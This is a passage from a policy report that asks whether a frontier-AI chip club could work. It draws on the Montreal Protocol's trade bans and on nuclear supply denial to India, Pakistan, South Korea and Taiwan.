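Barrett writes that members have never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. This claim fits the export ban better than the import ban. The import ban on the chemicals applied from 1990, when several large countries were still outside the protocol, but South Korea, China and India had all joined by the time the export ban began in 1993.

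The statistical evidence comes from *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016), which models ratification as a game in which governments decide in each period whether to join, and uses the actual ratification dates to estimate how one country's decision affected others. Barrett and Dannenberg report Wagner's finding that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt because of the trade restriction. The estimate depends on his model, since countries that join at about the same time may also be reacting to the same scientific news. It describes the average country, so it cannot show why any one government joined.

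The trade restrictions may have influenced South Korea, whose economy depended on exporting refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics, but the evidence is unclear. South Korea joined the protocol on 27 February 1992 and accepted the London amendments on 10 December, according to UNEP. The export ban took effect three weeks later. However, a case study by the OECD (2003) notes that Korea had already passed a law to limit CFCs in 1990. The study attributes Korea's active participation to evidence that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected, and does not give the trade ban as a reason for joining.

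The study shows that Korea made CFCs itself and exported about 1,000 tonnes of the original chemicals a year, so it could have supplied much of its own need. But products that used CFCs could not be sold in most export markets, so its manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone. They imported all of the most common HFC, and those imports rose from 2,936 tonnes in 1997 to 3,997 in 2001. Korea was therefore probably more worried about losing customers than losing suppliers. A club that only refuses to sell chips would leave out the loss of customers, which was half of the Protocol's penalty.

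Korea also found the limits easier to meet than it had expected. The government planned to halve production and consumption of the original chemicals by the end of 2005, but cut them by 69% between 1992 and 2001. A tax of at most 30 cents a kilogram on the chemicals paid for loans to national research institutes developing alternatives.

### Why China and India also wanted money

China and India stayed out of the 1987 treaty. Both had huge home markets, many people who did not yet own a refrigerator, and some CFC production of their own, so the trade ban threatened them less than it did an export-driven economy like Korea's. In the model above, their g was small and their c was large. Other countries still needed them to join, because growing Chinese and Indian demand could have cancelled out much of the reduction made elsewhere.

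The London amendments to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. Each donor's share is based on the scale used for United Nations dues. Barrett puts total contributions at $2.27 billion by July 2007, or roughly $140 million a year. Developing countries also had easier limits at first, although they eventually had to meet the same limits as everyone else.

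The London changes also covered technology. A country that closes its CFC plants must buy substitutes from the few foreign firms that make them, unless it learns to make its own. A fund that only covered costs would have left China and India dependent on those firms. Medium-sized countries have a similar worry about dependence in frontier AI, which free chips would not remove.

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The usual explanation is that payments from the fund persuaded them, and the order of events supports this, since both had refused to join when the treaty had trade bans but no fund. However, both also joined shortly before the export ban took effect, so the dates alone cannot show that the payments would have been enough without it. The two probably worked together. The ban made staying out less attractive each year, and the fund made joining cheap enough for that pressure to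 persuade them.

### Why joining was cheap

Barrett warns that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. Industry disputed the science for years, and chemical companies did not have a full set of replacements ready in 1987. But the firms that made CFCs were also the best placed to develop substitutes, and the treaty created a market for these as it closed the market for CFCs. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the treaty also gave companies the certainty to invest in a more expensive refrigerant, knowing that their competitors would soon have to give up the cheap one.

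Governments had a strong reason to act even without the trade ban. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals cost little by comparison. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists agreed on the cause, and that for some influential states the benefits justified cutting CFCs even if no one else did. These states needed no penalty to join, and their large early membership made the ban a serious threat to the rest.

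No government thought CFCs would determine which country dominated the world. Halons came closest to strategic value, since armed forces used them to put out fires in aircraft and vehicles, but there were other ways to fight fires. A country that gave up CFCs did not become weaker than a neighbour that kept them. The strategic stake S in the participation condition was therefore close to zero, and the only cost of the limits was the expense of switching.

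The Montreal Protocol's denial of CFCs could also be weak, because they were worth so little to the states that joined. An outsider with its own chemical plant could have kept making CFCs indefinitely, so it was almost certain to have them without joining. By contrast, even a small remaining chance of getting frontier AI may be worth more to an outsider than membership in a chip club.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

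The clearest similarity between chips and CFCs is that a few firms control supply, though chips are probably harder to replace than CFCs were. A country can build a CFC plant with ordinary chemical engineering, whereas China has spent years trying to copy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Members of an AI club would also have the same reason as the protocol's members to carry out a threat to cut off trade, because selling chips to outsiders would let dangerous training move abroad. But they would lose sales, which gives them a reason not to carry it out, and the January 2026 terms let American firms sell some chips to China although it had accepted no limits on frontier AI in return.

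AI developers have quite different interests from CFC makers. A CFC maker could sell its customers a replacement, whereas a developer that stops training frontier models has no substitute for the abilities it gives up. Smaller models can do much everyday work, but they would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable system available. If researchers found a way to build equally capable systems that were demonstrably safe, a club could require that method, and leading developers might support the rule as the chemical companies came to support the ozone treaty.

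Agreement about the harm is also weaker for AI. Scientists could measure the thinning of the ozone layer and trace it to particular chemicals, while experts still disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. A government that doubts the danger sees little benefit in its own restraint, so it has to weigh the burden of the limits almost entirely against the penalty for refusing them.

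An AI club would also face the problem that defeated the last of the Protocol's trade bans. Customs officers can look for chips in a shipment, but they cannot tell whether a foreign company used a forbidden model to design a drug or write a program. A club could refuse to buy AI services that run on such a model, at least where it could identify the model, but it probably could not refuse ordinary goods and software made with it. Exporting countries would therefore face much less pressure than a country like South Korea did under the Protocol.

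The largest difference is rivalry. In Barrett's model, the cost c is the same whoever else has joined, so any 60 members are as good as any others. A state that fears a particular enemy loses little by accepting limits on AI if the enemy has accepted them too, but an enormous amount if it has not, and in that case a hundred other signatures may not change its mind. India and Pakistan faced this choice when they had to decide whether to give up nuclear weapons to keep access to foreign nuclear supplies.

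## India and Pakistan, which bore the loss of nuclear supplies

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts their nuclear material to weapons. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help from the members that possess it. The treaty has 191 members, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

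In the participation condition, V is reactors, fuel and training, and the strategic stake S is the bomb. India had a particular reason to think the offer was a bad one. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and the treaty let China keep its arsenal but would have barred India from building one.

### The gap in the suppliers' rules

For two decades the NPT hardly penalised states for staying out. It requires members to put safeguards on the nuclear goods they export, but not on the buyer's other nuclear facilities. An outsider could therefore buy a reactor, accept inspections there and keep its other facilities uninspected, while a member had to open all its civilian nuclear activities to inspection. The share s of the benefits that a state could get outside the club was close to one.

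India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the group's *Why was the NSG created?*, the test proved that a state could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. The group published its first guidelines in 1978, but its members could not agree to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. According to the group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, members then stopped meeting regularly until 1991.

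The suppliers adopted the stricter condition in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. Under the text in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), members should not authorise sales of listed nuclear goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it has safeguards on all its current and future peaceful nuclear activities. The exceptions are supplies essential to the safe operation of existing plants and sales under existing contracts. A year later the group wrote the condition into its guidelines, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. By 1992 India had been outside the treaty for 22 years and had tested a bomb, and Pakistan had the means to build one.

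### India's test and the fuel for Tarapur

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The test surprised Washington, partly because the intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of a test, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Post-Mortem on 1974 Indian Test Criticized Intelligence Community Performance* (2011). The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water for the reactor. In U.S. Senate hearings (1980), Senator John Glenn pointed out that Washington had warned India in writing four years before the test not to use American materials in any explosive.

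Canada suspended its nuclear help within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it permanently in 1976. At the Rajasthan power station, Canadian engineers had completed one reactor in 1973 and were still building a second. India finished the second reactor itself in 1981, thirteen years after construction began, and later built more at the same site to its own version of the Canadian design. The cut-off slowed India's programme but also led India to learn to build reactors without Canadian help.

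The United States kept supplying fuel. In a 1963 agreement, it had promised to provide all the enriched uranium that two American reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, would need over thirty years. In return, India promised to use only American fuel there, to accept safeguards, and not to extract plutonium from the spent fuel without American consent. By 1980 the United States had shipped more than 200 tons.

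The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of US nuclear exports after a grace period of about two years. India replied that it would open all its plants to inspection when every other state did so, including the nuclear-weapon states. In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license another 38 tons of fuel for Tarapur, and in June President Carter overruled it.

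Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, explained the decision to the senators. India considered itself bound by the 1963 agreement only while the fuel kept coming, so withholding it might free India to reprocess the spent fuel and abandon the safeguards. Washington also wanted better relations with India after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Moscow had just sold India $1.6 billion of arms on generous terms and might be glad to supply the fuel instead.

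Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified against sending the fuel, called the spent fuel "a kind of hostage" and estimated that it contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. He thought the United States was giving in to blackmail and would gain little, because India would consider itself free of all obligations when the agreement expired in 1993. The House of Representatives voted against the shipment, but the Senate allowed it by 48 votes to 46.

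Goods already delivered can therefore give the buyer leverage over the seller. A chip club would face a similar problem, since a member that quit would keep the chips it had already received and could use them in ways it had promised not to.

In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would take over supplying fuel to Tarapur under the same safeguards. France stopped after the suppliers' 1992 rule, and China, which had not joined the group, sold India the fuel. Russia sent more in 2001, relying on the safety exception over American objections, and Tarapur kept running throughout. Russia also built two large reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, under a deal it dated to 1988, using the exception for existing contracts.

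### What denial cost India's power programme

Indian planners in the 1980s aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country reached less than 3,000. The loss of foreign supplies was only partly to blame, because money was short and construction was slow even where India needed nothing from abroad.

The effect of the fuel shortage is easier to estimate. India has little uranium ore, most of it poor, and the suppliers' rule kept it from importing uranium for the reactors it had built itself, which made up most of its fleet. The fleet ran at about 90% of capacity in 2002–03, about 50% in 2008–09, and about 80% in 2012–13, once imports had resumed. With about 4,100 megawatts installed, the 30-point gap between the last two figures is about 11 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 1.5% of the electricity that India's utilities then generated. The rule was probably responsible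 for only part of that loss, since India had also been slow to open new mines of its own.

A country that burned mostly coal could bear the loss of nuclear supplies. The loss would have done far more harm to a state that relied on nuclear power for a third of its electricity, such as South Korea. The harm from losing access to chips likewise depends on how much a country already uses them, and many governments have only begun to do so.

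### The 1998 sanctions and the deal that ended India's isolation

India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May. American law required President Clinton to impose sanctions on both countries. According to *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, a Congressional Research Service report (LePoer, Medalia and colleagues, 1998), he had to end most aid, arms sales, military finance and government-backed credit, and bar exports of certain technology. The United States also had to oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank, whose largest single borrower was India.

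The Arms Control Association reported that India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said in 2001 that "sanctions had no meaning" for the economy, apart from certain defence supplies. He had good reason to play down the losses in public, but India's economy was large and mostly domestic, and the sanctions did not change its nuclear policy.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from the full-scope safeguards condition in September 2008, and the US-India agreement took effect on 6 December that year. By then the United States wanted India as a partner in balancing China, and American firms hoped to sell it reactors.

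India accepted some limits in return:

- It separated its civilian plants from its military ones and put 14 of its 22 reactors, finished or under construction, under permanent safeguards.
- It signed an additional agreement giving the IAEA more information about the civilian side.
- It repeated its voluntary promise not to test, and aligned its export rules with the suppliers' guidelines.

After refusing to join the NPT for four decades, India regained access to most nuclear supplies without joining. It kept its weapons and accepted no cap on them or on the plutonium it makes for them. Eight reactors stayed outside inspection, and critics objected that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. India now has about 190 warheads. Even Canada, the first country to cut India off, agreed in 2015 to sell it uranium.

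The limits still benefited the suppliers, because they let inspectors into reactors that had never been open to them. In return for supplies, India accepted the limits that constrained it least. An AI club might reach a similar bargain, with inspectors in a country's commercial data centres and none in its military ones, but this would not stop the country's most dangerous work.

### Pakistan's decision and the first American cut-offs

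Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that Pakistanis would "eat grass" if necessary to get a bomb, a remark usually dated to 1965, when he was foreign minister. He decided to pursue one in January 1972, when he was president, weeks after a war with India in which Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. His remark describes an extreme case of the participation condition, in which S is so large that no loss of V could match it.

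Pakistan first tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) collects declassified papers on American attempts to stop the sale. The Carter administration cut off development aid to Pakistan in September 1977 without announcing it. France cancelled the sale in 1978, and in October of that year the administration offered to resume aid, with $37 million of projects and $40 million of food ready.

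By then Pakistan had a second route to the bomb. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen plans for uranium centrifuges from a European enrichment company in the Netherlands, and a network of buyers was ordering the parts separately in Europe. Many of the parts were ordinary industrial goods. American analysts had assumed for years that Pakistan would use plutonium, and they learned of the centrifuges only in 1978.

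On 6 April 1979 the United States again suspended aid to Pakistan, under a law that barred aid to countries importing enrichment technology without safeguards. A press report from that month, *Pakistan blasts U.S. after $45M in aid is cut off*, quotes a Pakistani official who said his country would accept inspection "on an equal, non-discriminatory basis", meaning that India should be inspected too.

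Even as they cut off aid to Pakistan, American officials agreed that doing so would complicate the American position in the Persian Gulf region and would not help to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive. In March 1979, two assistant secretaries of state proposed instead to give Pakistan $290 million in military and economic aid to calm its fear of India. Their colleagues rejected the idea, partly because Congress would never approve money for a country that was so evidently building a bomb.

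### How Afghanistan reversed the penalty

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Pakistan became the route through which the United States could supply the Afghan resistance. Within weeks Carter offered Pakistan $400 million. General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, called the offer "peanuts" and wanted more money and a guarantee against attack by India. Ronald Reagan's government then agreed to $3.2 billion over six years, about seventy times the aid Carter had cut.

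The law against helping Pakistan remained in force. The United States could give aid between 1982 and 1990 only because presidents kept waiving it (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000). US officials argued over whether to enforce "red lines" on Pakistan's nuclear work (Burr, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, 2015). Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983 and tested the other components over the next two years.

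Congress responded in 1985 with the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that the aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this every year until October 1990, when Bush declined, twenty months after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The cut-off ended aid worth over half a billion dollars a year and left 28 F-16 fighters, for which Pakistan had paid about $650 million, in storage in the United States.

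The timing mattered more than the amount of money. The United States paid Pakistan while denial might still have kept it from finishing the bomb, then penalized it once the bomb was within reach. By 1990 the penalty could no longer lower q, Pakistan's chance of success, because Pakistan had largely succeeded.

After India's tests in May 1998, Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif several times and sent a delegation to Islamabad to ask him not to test. The United States offered to release the F-16s, seek repeal of the Pressler amendment, and provide new aid, which Sharif later put at $5 billion. Pakistan tested seventeen days after India's first explosion. Sharif faced enormous pressure at home to test, and nothing in the package would have protected Pakistan from an Indian attack as directly as a proven weapon.

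Pakistan was much less able than India to withstand the consequences. It fell behind on its debts to the United States later in 1998, and its foreign debt stood at $30.7 billion at the end of 1999. Its decision to test anyway is strong evidence that the size of the penalty was not the deciding factor.

### Why a rival next door outweighed the loss

Pakistan's leaders cared most about what India would do, so the value of other states' restraint, R, depended almost entirely on India. In March 1979 Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, told the Americans that Pakistan would support a nuclear-free zone in South Asia, a joint declaration to that effect, or inspections in both countries. Three months later the American ambassador in Delhi asked India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, about a formal agreement. Desai declined, saying that he had already made his own pledge and that Pakistan could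 do the same. He also warned that if Pakistan was about to test a bomb, he would act at once "to smash it".

It is hard to know how seriously to take Shahi's offer. In the same talks he claimed that Pakistan could not pursue a nuclear option, although it was then buying centrifuge parts across Europe. Zia had invited American experts to inspect any site they liked, but his foreign ministry then refused to admit them. Pakistan may have proposed joint limits because it expected India to reject them.

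China would have been an obstacle even to an honest offer. A State Department planner wrote in 1979 that China's weapons had been a significant motive for India's programme and that any negotiation would have to include the Chinese. The treaty could not reassure India about China because it allowed China to keep its weapons, and India could not reassure Pakistan while it lacked reassurance itself. The club could not offer either country its rival's restraint.

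The American ambassador in Islamabad, Arthur Hummel, concluded that controls on suppliers would only "buy time" and that only a security guarantee against India might get Pakistan to stop. A guarantee reduces S instead of raising the penalty. But it would have put the United States at risk of a war with India, and Washington never gave one that satisfied Zia. During the 1979 talks, Christopher asked an aide whether he would seek nuclear weapons if he were president of Pakistan, and the aide replied, "Yes, but I would be acting irrationally."

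### How the penalties faded

Most of the American penalties ended because Washington came to want something else more.

| Penalty | Began | Eased or ended | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid to Pakistan, over the French plant | September 1977 | October 1978 | France cancelled the sale |
| US aid to Pakistan, over enrichment | April 1979 | New offer early 1980, waivers from 1982 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
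| US fuel for Tarapur | Licence refused May 1980 | June 1980 | Soviet invasion, wish for better ties with India |
| US aid to Pakistan, Pressler amendment | October 1990 | Economic aid eligible 1995, military aid 2001 | Congress narrowed the law, then the attacks of 11 September |
| US sanctions on both after the 1998 tests | May 1998 | July 1998 to September 2001 | Farm exports, then the attacks of 11 September |
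| Nuclear trade with India | 1974 | September 2008 | American wish for a partner against China |

Only the French cancellation met the demand behind the penalty, and Pakistan was already buying centrifuge parts by then.

The 1998 sanctions weakened fastest. Pakistan was a large buyer of American wheat, and Congress exempted farm credits on 14 July, about six weeks after Pakistan's last test. In October it let the president waive most of the economic measures for a year, and a year later it made the power permanent and extended it to military sales. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan again for a war in Afghanistan. On 22 September, Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries.

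The US government quickly proposed $600 million in aid for Pakistan and rescheduled $379 million of its debt, which cleared the arrears that had blocked further help. Congress then let the president waive a separate ban on aid to governments that had come to power in a coup. Of the hundreds of Indian and Pakistani organisations that had needed special export licences after the tests, 24 still needed them.

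A state that expects suppliers to relent will give the penalty less weight. In the invented example from the first part of the report, membership gives the state 60 in benefits it could not get outside, the stake is 1,000, and the state joins if its chance of success is below 6%. Suppose the 60 is spread evenly over ten years. If officials expect the suppliers to relent after four years, the state loses only 24 by staying out, and they will refuse to join if they think its chance of success is above 2.4%. Even if the penalty were twice as harsh, the state would lose only 48 over those four years, less than the 60 it would lose if the original penalty lasted all ten.

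Inconsistent treatment also weakened the threat. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over a plant that had not yet produced enough uranium for a bomb. A year later it sent nuclear fuel to India, which had already exploded a nuclear device. The shipment angered the Pakistanis more than the aid cut had, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and Pakistan at the Crossroads*.

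The last row of the table suggests that some penalties can last. Aid depended on one government, which could restore it whenever its priorities changed. Nuclear trade depended on dozens of suppliers that acted by consensus, and India waited 34 years for an exemption from their restrictions. Pakistan has never received one, although trade with China has greatly reduced the harm. Chinese companies built all six of Pakistan's working power reactors, which supplied nearly a fifth of its electricity in 2023, a far larger share than India gets from its own. China joined the suppliers' group in 2004 and claims that its earlier agreements with Pakistan cover the later sales.

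Chips are more like nuclear goods than aid, because a buyer can use them directly to do what the club forbids. That is a reason to expect a chip penalty to last longer than most of the penalties in the table. But the strictest chip controls come largely from the United States, which can relax them on its own, as it did for some sales to China in January 2026.

### Whether denial delayed the bomb and deterred others

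Defenders of the nuclear controls argue that the controls made India's and Pakistan's programmes slower and more expensive, and that other states learned from their experience. They do not claim that the controls stopped either country.

Losing nuclear supplies probably did delay Pakistan, though modestly. American intelligence estimated in 1975 that Pakistan could have a plutonium weapon as early as 1978 if it got a reprocessing plant. France's refusal to supply the plant closed that route, and Pakistan didn't have the uranium for a weapon until 1983. The five-year gap is an upper limit on the delay, because the 1975 estimate gave the earliest feasible date and a previous estimate had ruled out a weapon before 1980.

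Blocking the centrifuge parts was harder. The United States and Britain ran a secret diplomatic campaign against Pakistan's purchases between 1978 and 1981, according to the Wilson Center. British officials moved too late to stop a shipment of the electrical inverters that centrifuges need, and Pakistan soon learned to make its own. According to an American warning report of January 1979, export controls could "marginally complicate" the programme, since Pakistan probably already had the critical designs and expertise. European governments were also reluctant to press harder. When the American envoy Gerard Smith visited their capitals in November 1979, the French told him that they had done enough, and the British said that the solution lay with India.

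India's case is less useful for judging how much supply cutoffs delay a weapons program, because Canada and the United States had already supplied the reactor and heavy water used to make the plutonium for its 1974 test, and India then chose to wait 24 years before testing again.

A delay helps only if the suppliers use the time it gives them. In South Asia they used it to seek a regional settlement, failed, and then dropped the pressure to pursue their goals in Afghanistan. In an AI race, a delay of two or three years could matter much more because the technology changes quickly, but it could also end before rivals agree on anything.

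It is harder to judge from India and Pakistan whether the loss of supplies deterred other states, because a state that gives up on nuclear weapons early leaves little evidence. American officials certainly considered deterrence. A paper on India's 1974 test, released by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued that other potential nuclear states were "unquestionably scrutinizing" the response to India, and that Washington should weigh the effect on them as well as on India.

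Besides Pakistan, the 1975 intelligence estimate gave dates by which seven governments could have had a simple nuclear device: Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Yugoslavia and South Africa. Only South Africa built one, and it later dismantled its weapons. The threat of denial may have worked on the other six, but there are other explanations. Argentina and Brazil settled their rivalry, for example, and Yugoslavia had no nuclear-armed neighbour that it was likely to fight alone. The threat's effect is easiest to see in South Korea and Taiwan, which both had a dangerous enemy close by, as Pakistan did, but relied on the United States for protection.

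## South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up weapons work under threat of denial

South Korea and Taiwan were both working towards a nuclear weapon in the mid-1970s, and both gave in to American pressure. The United States protected them, supplied their reactors, sold them arms and bought many of their exports, so it could withhold far more than nuclear fuel. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the result came from the threat to their supplies and how much from their dependence on American protection.

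### Why South Korea wanted a bomb

In January 1968 North Korean commandos sent to kill President Park Chung-hee got within a kilometre of his residence in Seoul before South Korean forces stopped them. Washington refused Park's requests for retaliatory air strikes, and in 1970 it decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. Kim Jong-pil, who later became prime minister, recalled that Park told him that year to look into atomic bombs because nobody knew when the rest of the Americans would leave. Kwanghoon Han (2023), in *The Failed Plan*, adds that a third of the population lived in Seoul, 30 miles from the border.

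Park's officials began planning in 1972, and he authorised warhead design in December 1974. By mid-1976 the secret effort, Project 890, had about 50 people working on warheads and more than 250 on missiles, according to a 1978 CIA report analysed in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011).

The project still needed plutonium. A power reactor produces some in its fuel, but extracting it requires a reprocessing plant. South Korea arranged to buy a small one from France. When the Korean ambassador told American officials that the plant was too small to matter, they replied that a year of continuous running would yield 20 kilograms, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. He called the point "devastating". Burr (2017) includes the exchange among the declassified papers in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part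 I*. American intelligence thought South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it broke the rules on inspection.

### What Canada and France did

Canada was negotiating to sell South Korea a power reactor. India had just made a bomb with plutonium from a Canadian reactor, so Canada wanted South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the sale. South Korea had signed the treaty in 1968, but its intelligence service and defence ministry opposed ratification. South Korea ratified it in April 1975, and Canadian diplomats told the Americans that President Park had decided to do so largely because of the reactor sale.

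Park ratified the treaty only four months after authorising warhead design, and he did not stop the design work. Burr suggests he may have hoped to develop the parts of a weapon in secret while remaining a member. This makes ratification a less clear case of a state accepting limits to get an input than it first appears. It did put his reactors under inspection, which made it harder to divert plutonium unnoticed.

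Canada also obtained a veto over reprocessing any fuel used in its reactors, and the United States got South Korea to accept that Washington had the same right over American fuel. The two vetoes left the French plant with little fuel it could lawfully process.

France's representative at the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Americans that reprocessing plants made little money and that France would let South Korea cancel its contract if somebody reimbursed the manufacturer, Saint-Gobain. France would not break the contract itself, so the United States still had to get South Korea to cancel.

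### The threat over the reactor loans

The main American threat concerned a second power reactor at Kori, on the south coast. To buy it, South Korea needed $249 million in credits from the US Export-Import Bank, about 1% of its national output that year. Members of Congress had already postponed hearings on the loan because of the reprocessing plant. They were also asking what control Washington would have over the first load of fuel for the reactor already under construction there, according to a State Department telegram to the embassy in Seoul.

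In September 1975 and again on 23 October, South Korea refused to cancel the plant. Its officials said the plant was for training, offered to let Americans inspect it, and asked why Washington was not objecting to the much larger plant Japan was buying from France. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, reported that the unequal treatment clearly rankled. South Korea had also just joined the treaty, which promises members peaceful nuclear technology, and was now being told it could not have some of that technology. An AI club could provoke the same complaint if it lowered its compute thresholds soon after states joined.

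Two senior State Department officials told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in a memorandum of 18 November 1975 that the Koreans were partly bluffing and expected Washington to back down (Habib and Lord, 1975, *Korean Reprocessing*). The officials proposed warning South Korea that it would lose the credits and perhaps future US government help with nuclear power. But they ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, stopping private nuclear trade or threatening the security relationship. They also admitted that the Koreans could turn to other suppliers, since French companies were already discussing reactor sales with them.

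Kissinger approved the firmer approach on 2 December. On 19 December the State Department told Sneider to ask Park directly whether he would build the plant over American objections. In the same telegram, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), the United States offered to explore helping South Korea build factories to make reactor fuel if it cancelled the plant. Washington did not want to discuss details until South Korea had assured it that the plant would be given up, because it suspected that the Koreans might try to extract one promise after another while only postponing the plant.

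South Korea ended the talks with France in January 1976. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that Canada, France and the United States had dealt the plan a "knockout blow". Project 890 continued, without a source of plutonium, until Park suspended it that December.

### Whether the loans or the alliance changed Park's mind

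Scholars disagree about why Park gave way. Kwanghoon Han argues that the United States won by offering cooperation on nuclear energy. He criticises several historians who credit American military support, because they show only that Park received security promises at about the time he gave way. The criticism is fair, but Han's own case is easier to prove, because the December telegram explicitly ties help with fuel factories to cancellation of the plant, while diplomats rarely write down that they are trading troops for nuclear restraint.

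Hayes and Moon instead mostly credit demonstrations that the United States would fight for South Korea. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger met Park in August 1975, and American generals revised their war plan to include a rapid offensive into the North. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers overseeing the trimming of a poplar tree in the border zone. The United States responded with warships, daily B-52 flights and a large force to cut the tree down, a stronger response than Park had expected.

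The two accounts fit together better if Park made two decisions. The loan threat and the offer of fuel factories concerned the plant, which he gave up before the border incident. He suspended Project 890 after the show of force, when he had more reason to trust the alliance. The CIA thought that the project's poor progress and the lack of any immediate need for a weapon also strongly influenced him.

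It is less clear how far the United States threatened the alliance itself. Habib and Lord's plan excluded such a threat, but in the telegram a month later Washington told Sneider to say that South Korea was risking the two countries' "mutuality of interest". Hayes and Moon write that American officials later told Korean ministers directly that the programme endangered the alliance. In May 1976 Donald Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, warned his Korean counterpart that Washington would review its entire relationship with South Korea if it tried to build a bomb. Even without such a warning, Park would have had to consider that Congress might cut military support if it caught his government making nuclear weapons.

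President Jimmy Carter soon provided a rough test of what happens when protection weakens but supply controls stay in place. In January 1977 he ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and the remaining infantry division from South Korea. South Korea resumed missile work that September, and some of its nuclear researchers looked for activities that would keep the option of a bomb open. Yet in June 1978 the CIA found no evidence that the country was designing a weapon, trying to reprocess spent fuel or enrich uranium, or stockpiling material. Weaker protection seems to have revived the wish for a bomb, but without a plutonium plant South Korea had little chance of getting one. The test is imperfect because Carter later abandoned most of the withdrawal.

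General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power after Park's assassination in 1979, closed the weapons and missile institutes in 1982, according to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Yong-Sup Han, 2020). South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

### Taiwan's repeated promises

China's first nuclear test in 1964 persuaded Taiwan's leaders that they needed a bomb, and they doubted that American protection would prevent a nuclear attack, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*. Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor of the type India had used to make its plutonium. By 1974 the CIA believed that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme with "a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years.

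Like South Korea, Taiwan was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wanted a reprocessing plant. The United States confronted its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, and on 14 September 1976 he promised that Taiwan would not reprocess. Taiwan did not keep the promise, according to Taipei Times (1999). The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) reports that in 1977 international inspectors found signs that Taiwan was trying to use spent fuel outside the research reactor, in violation of the rules. Washington pressed again, and Taiwan closed its reprocessing laboratory and stopped the reactor for a time. In 1978 the United States raised new suspicions. Although Taiwan was a dependent ally, Washington remained unsure whether it had really stopped, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

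A cut-off of nuclear supplies would have hurt Taiwan far more than it hurt India. Taiwan was building six American-designed power reactors, which supplied about half its electricity by the mid-1980s and ran on enriched uranium that it could not make itself. The United States also bought almost half of Taiwan's exports and was its main source of arms.

Taiwan nonetheless resumed its weapons work. In the 1980s it began building new shielded rooms for handling spent fuel, breaking its 1976 promise. The United States learned of this from Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant. He fled to the United States in January 1988. The National Security Archive has also given the year as 1987, but Focus Taiwan reported that Chang said in January 2017 that he had left 29 years earlier. He said he feared that ambitious politicians would use the weapons.

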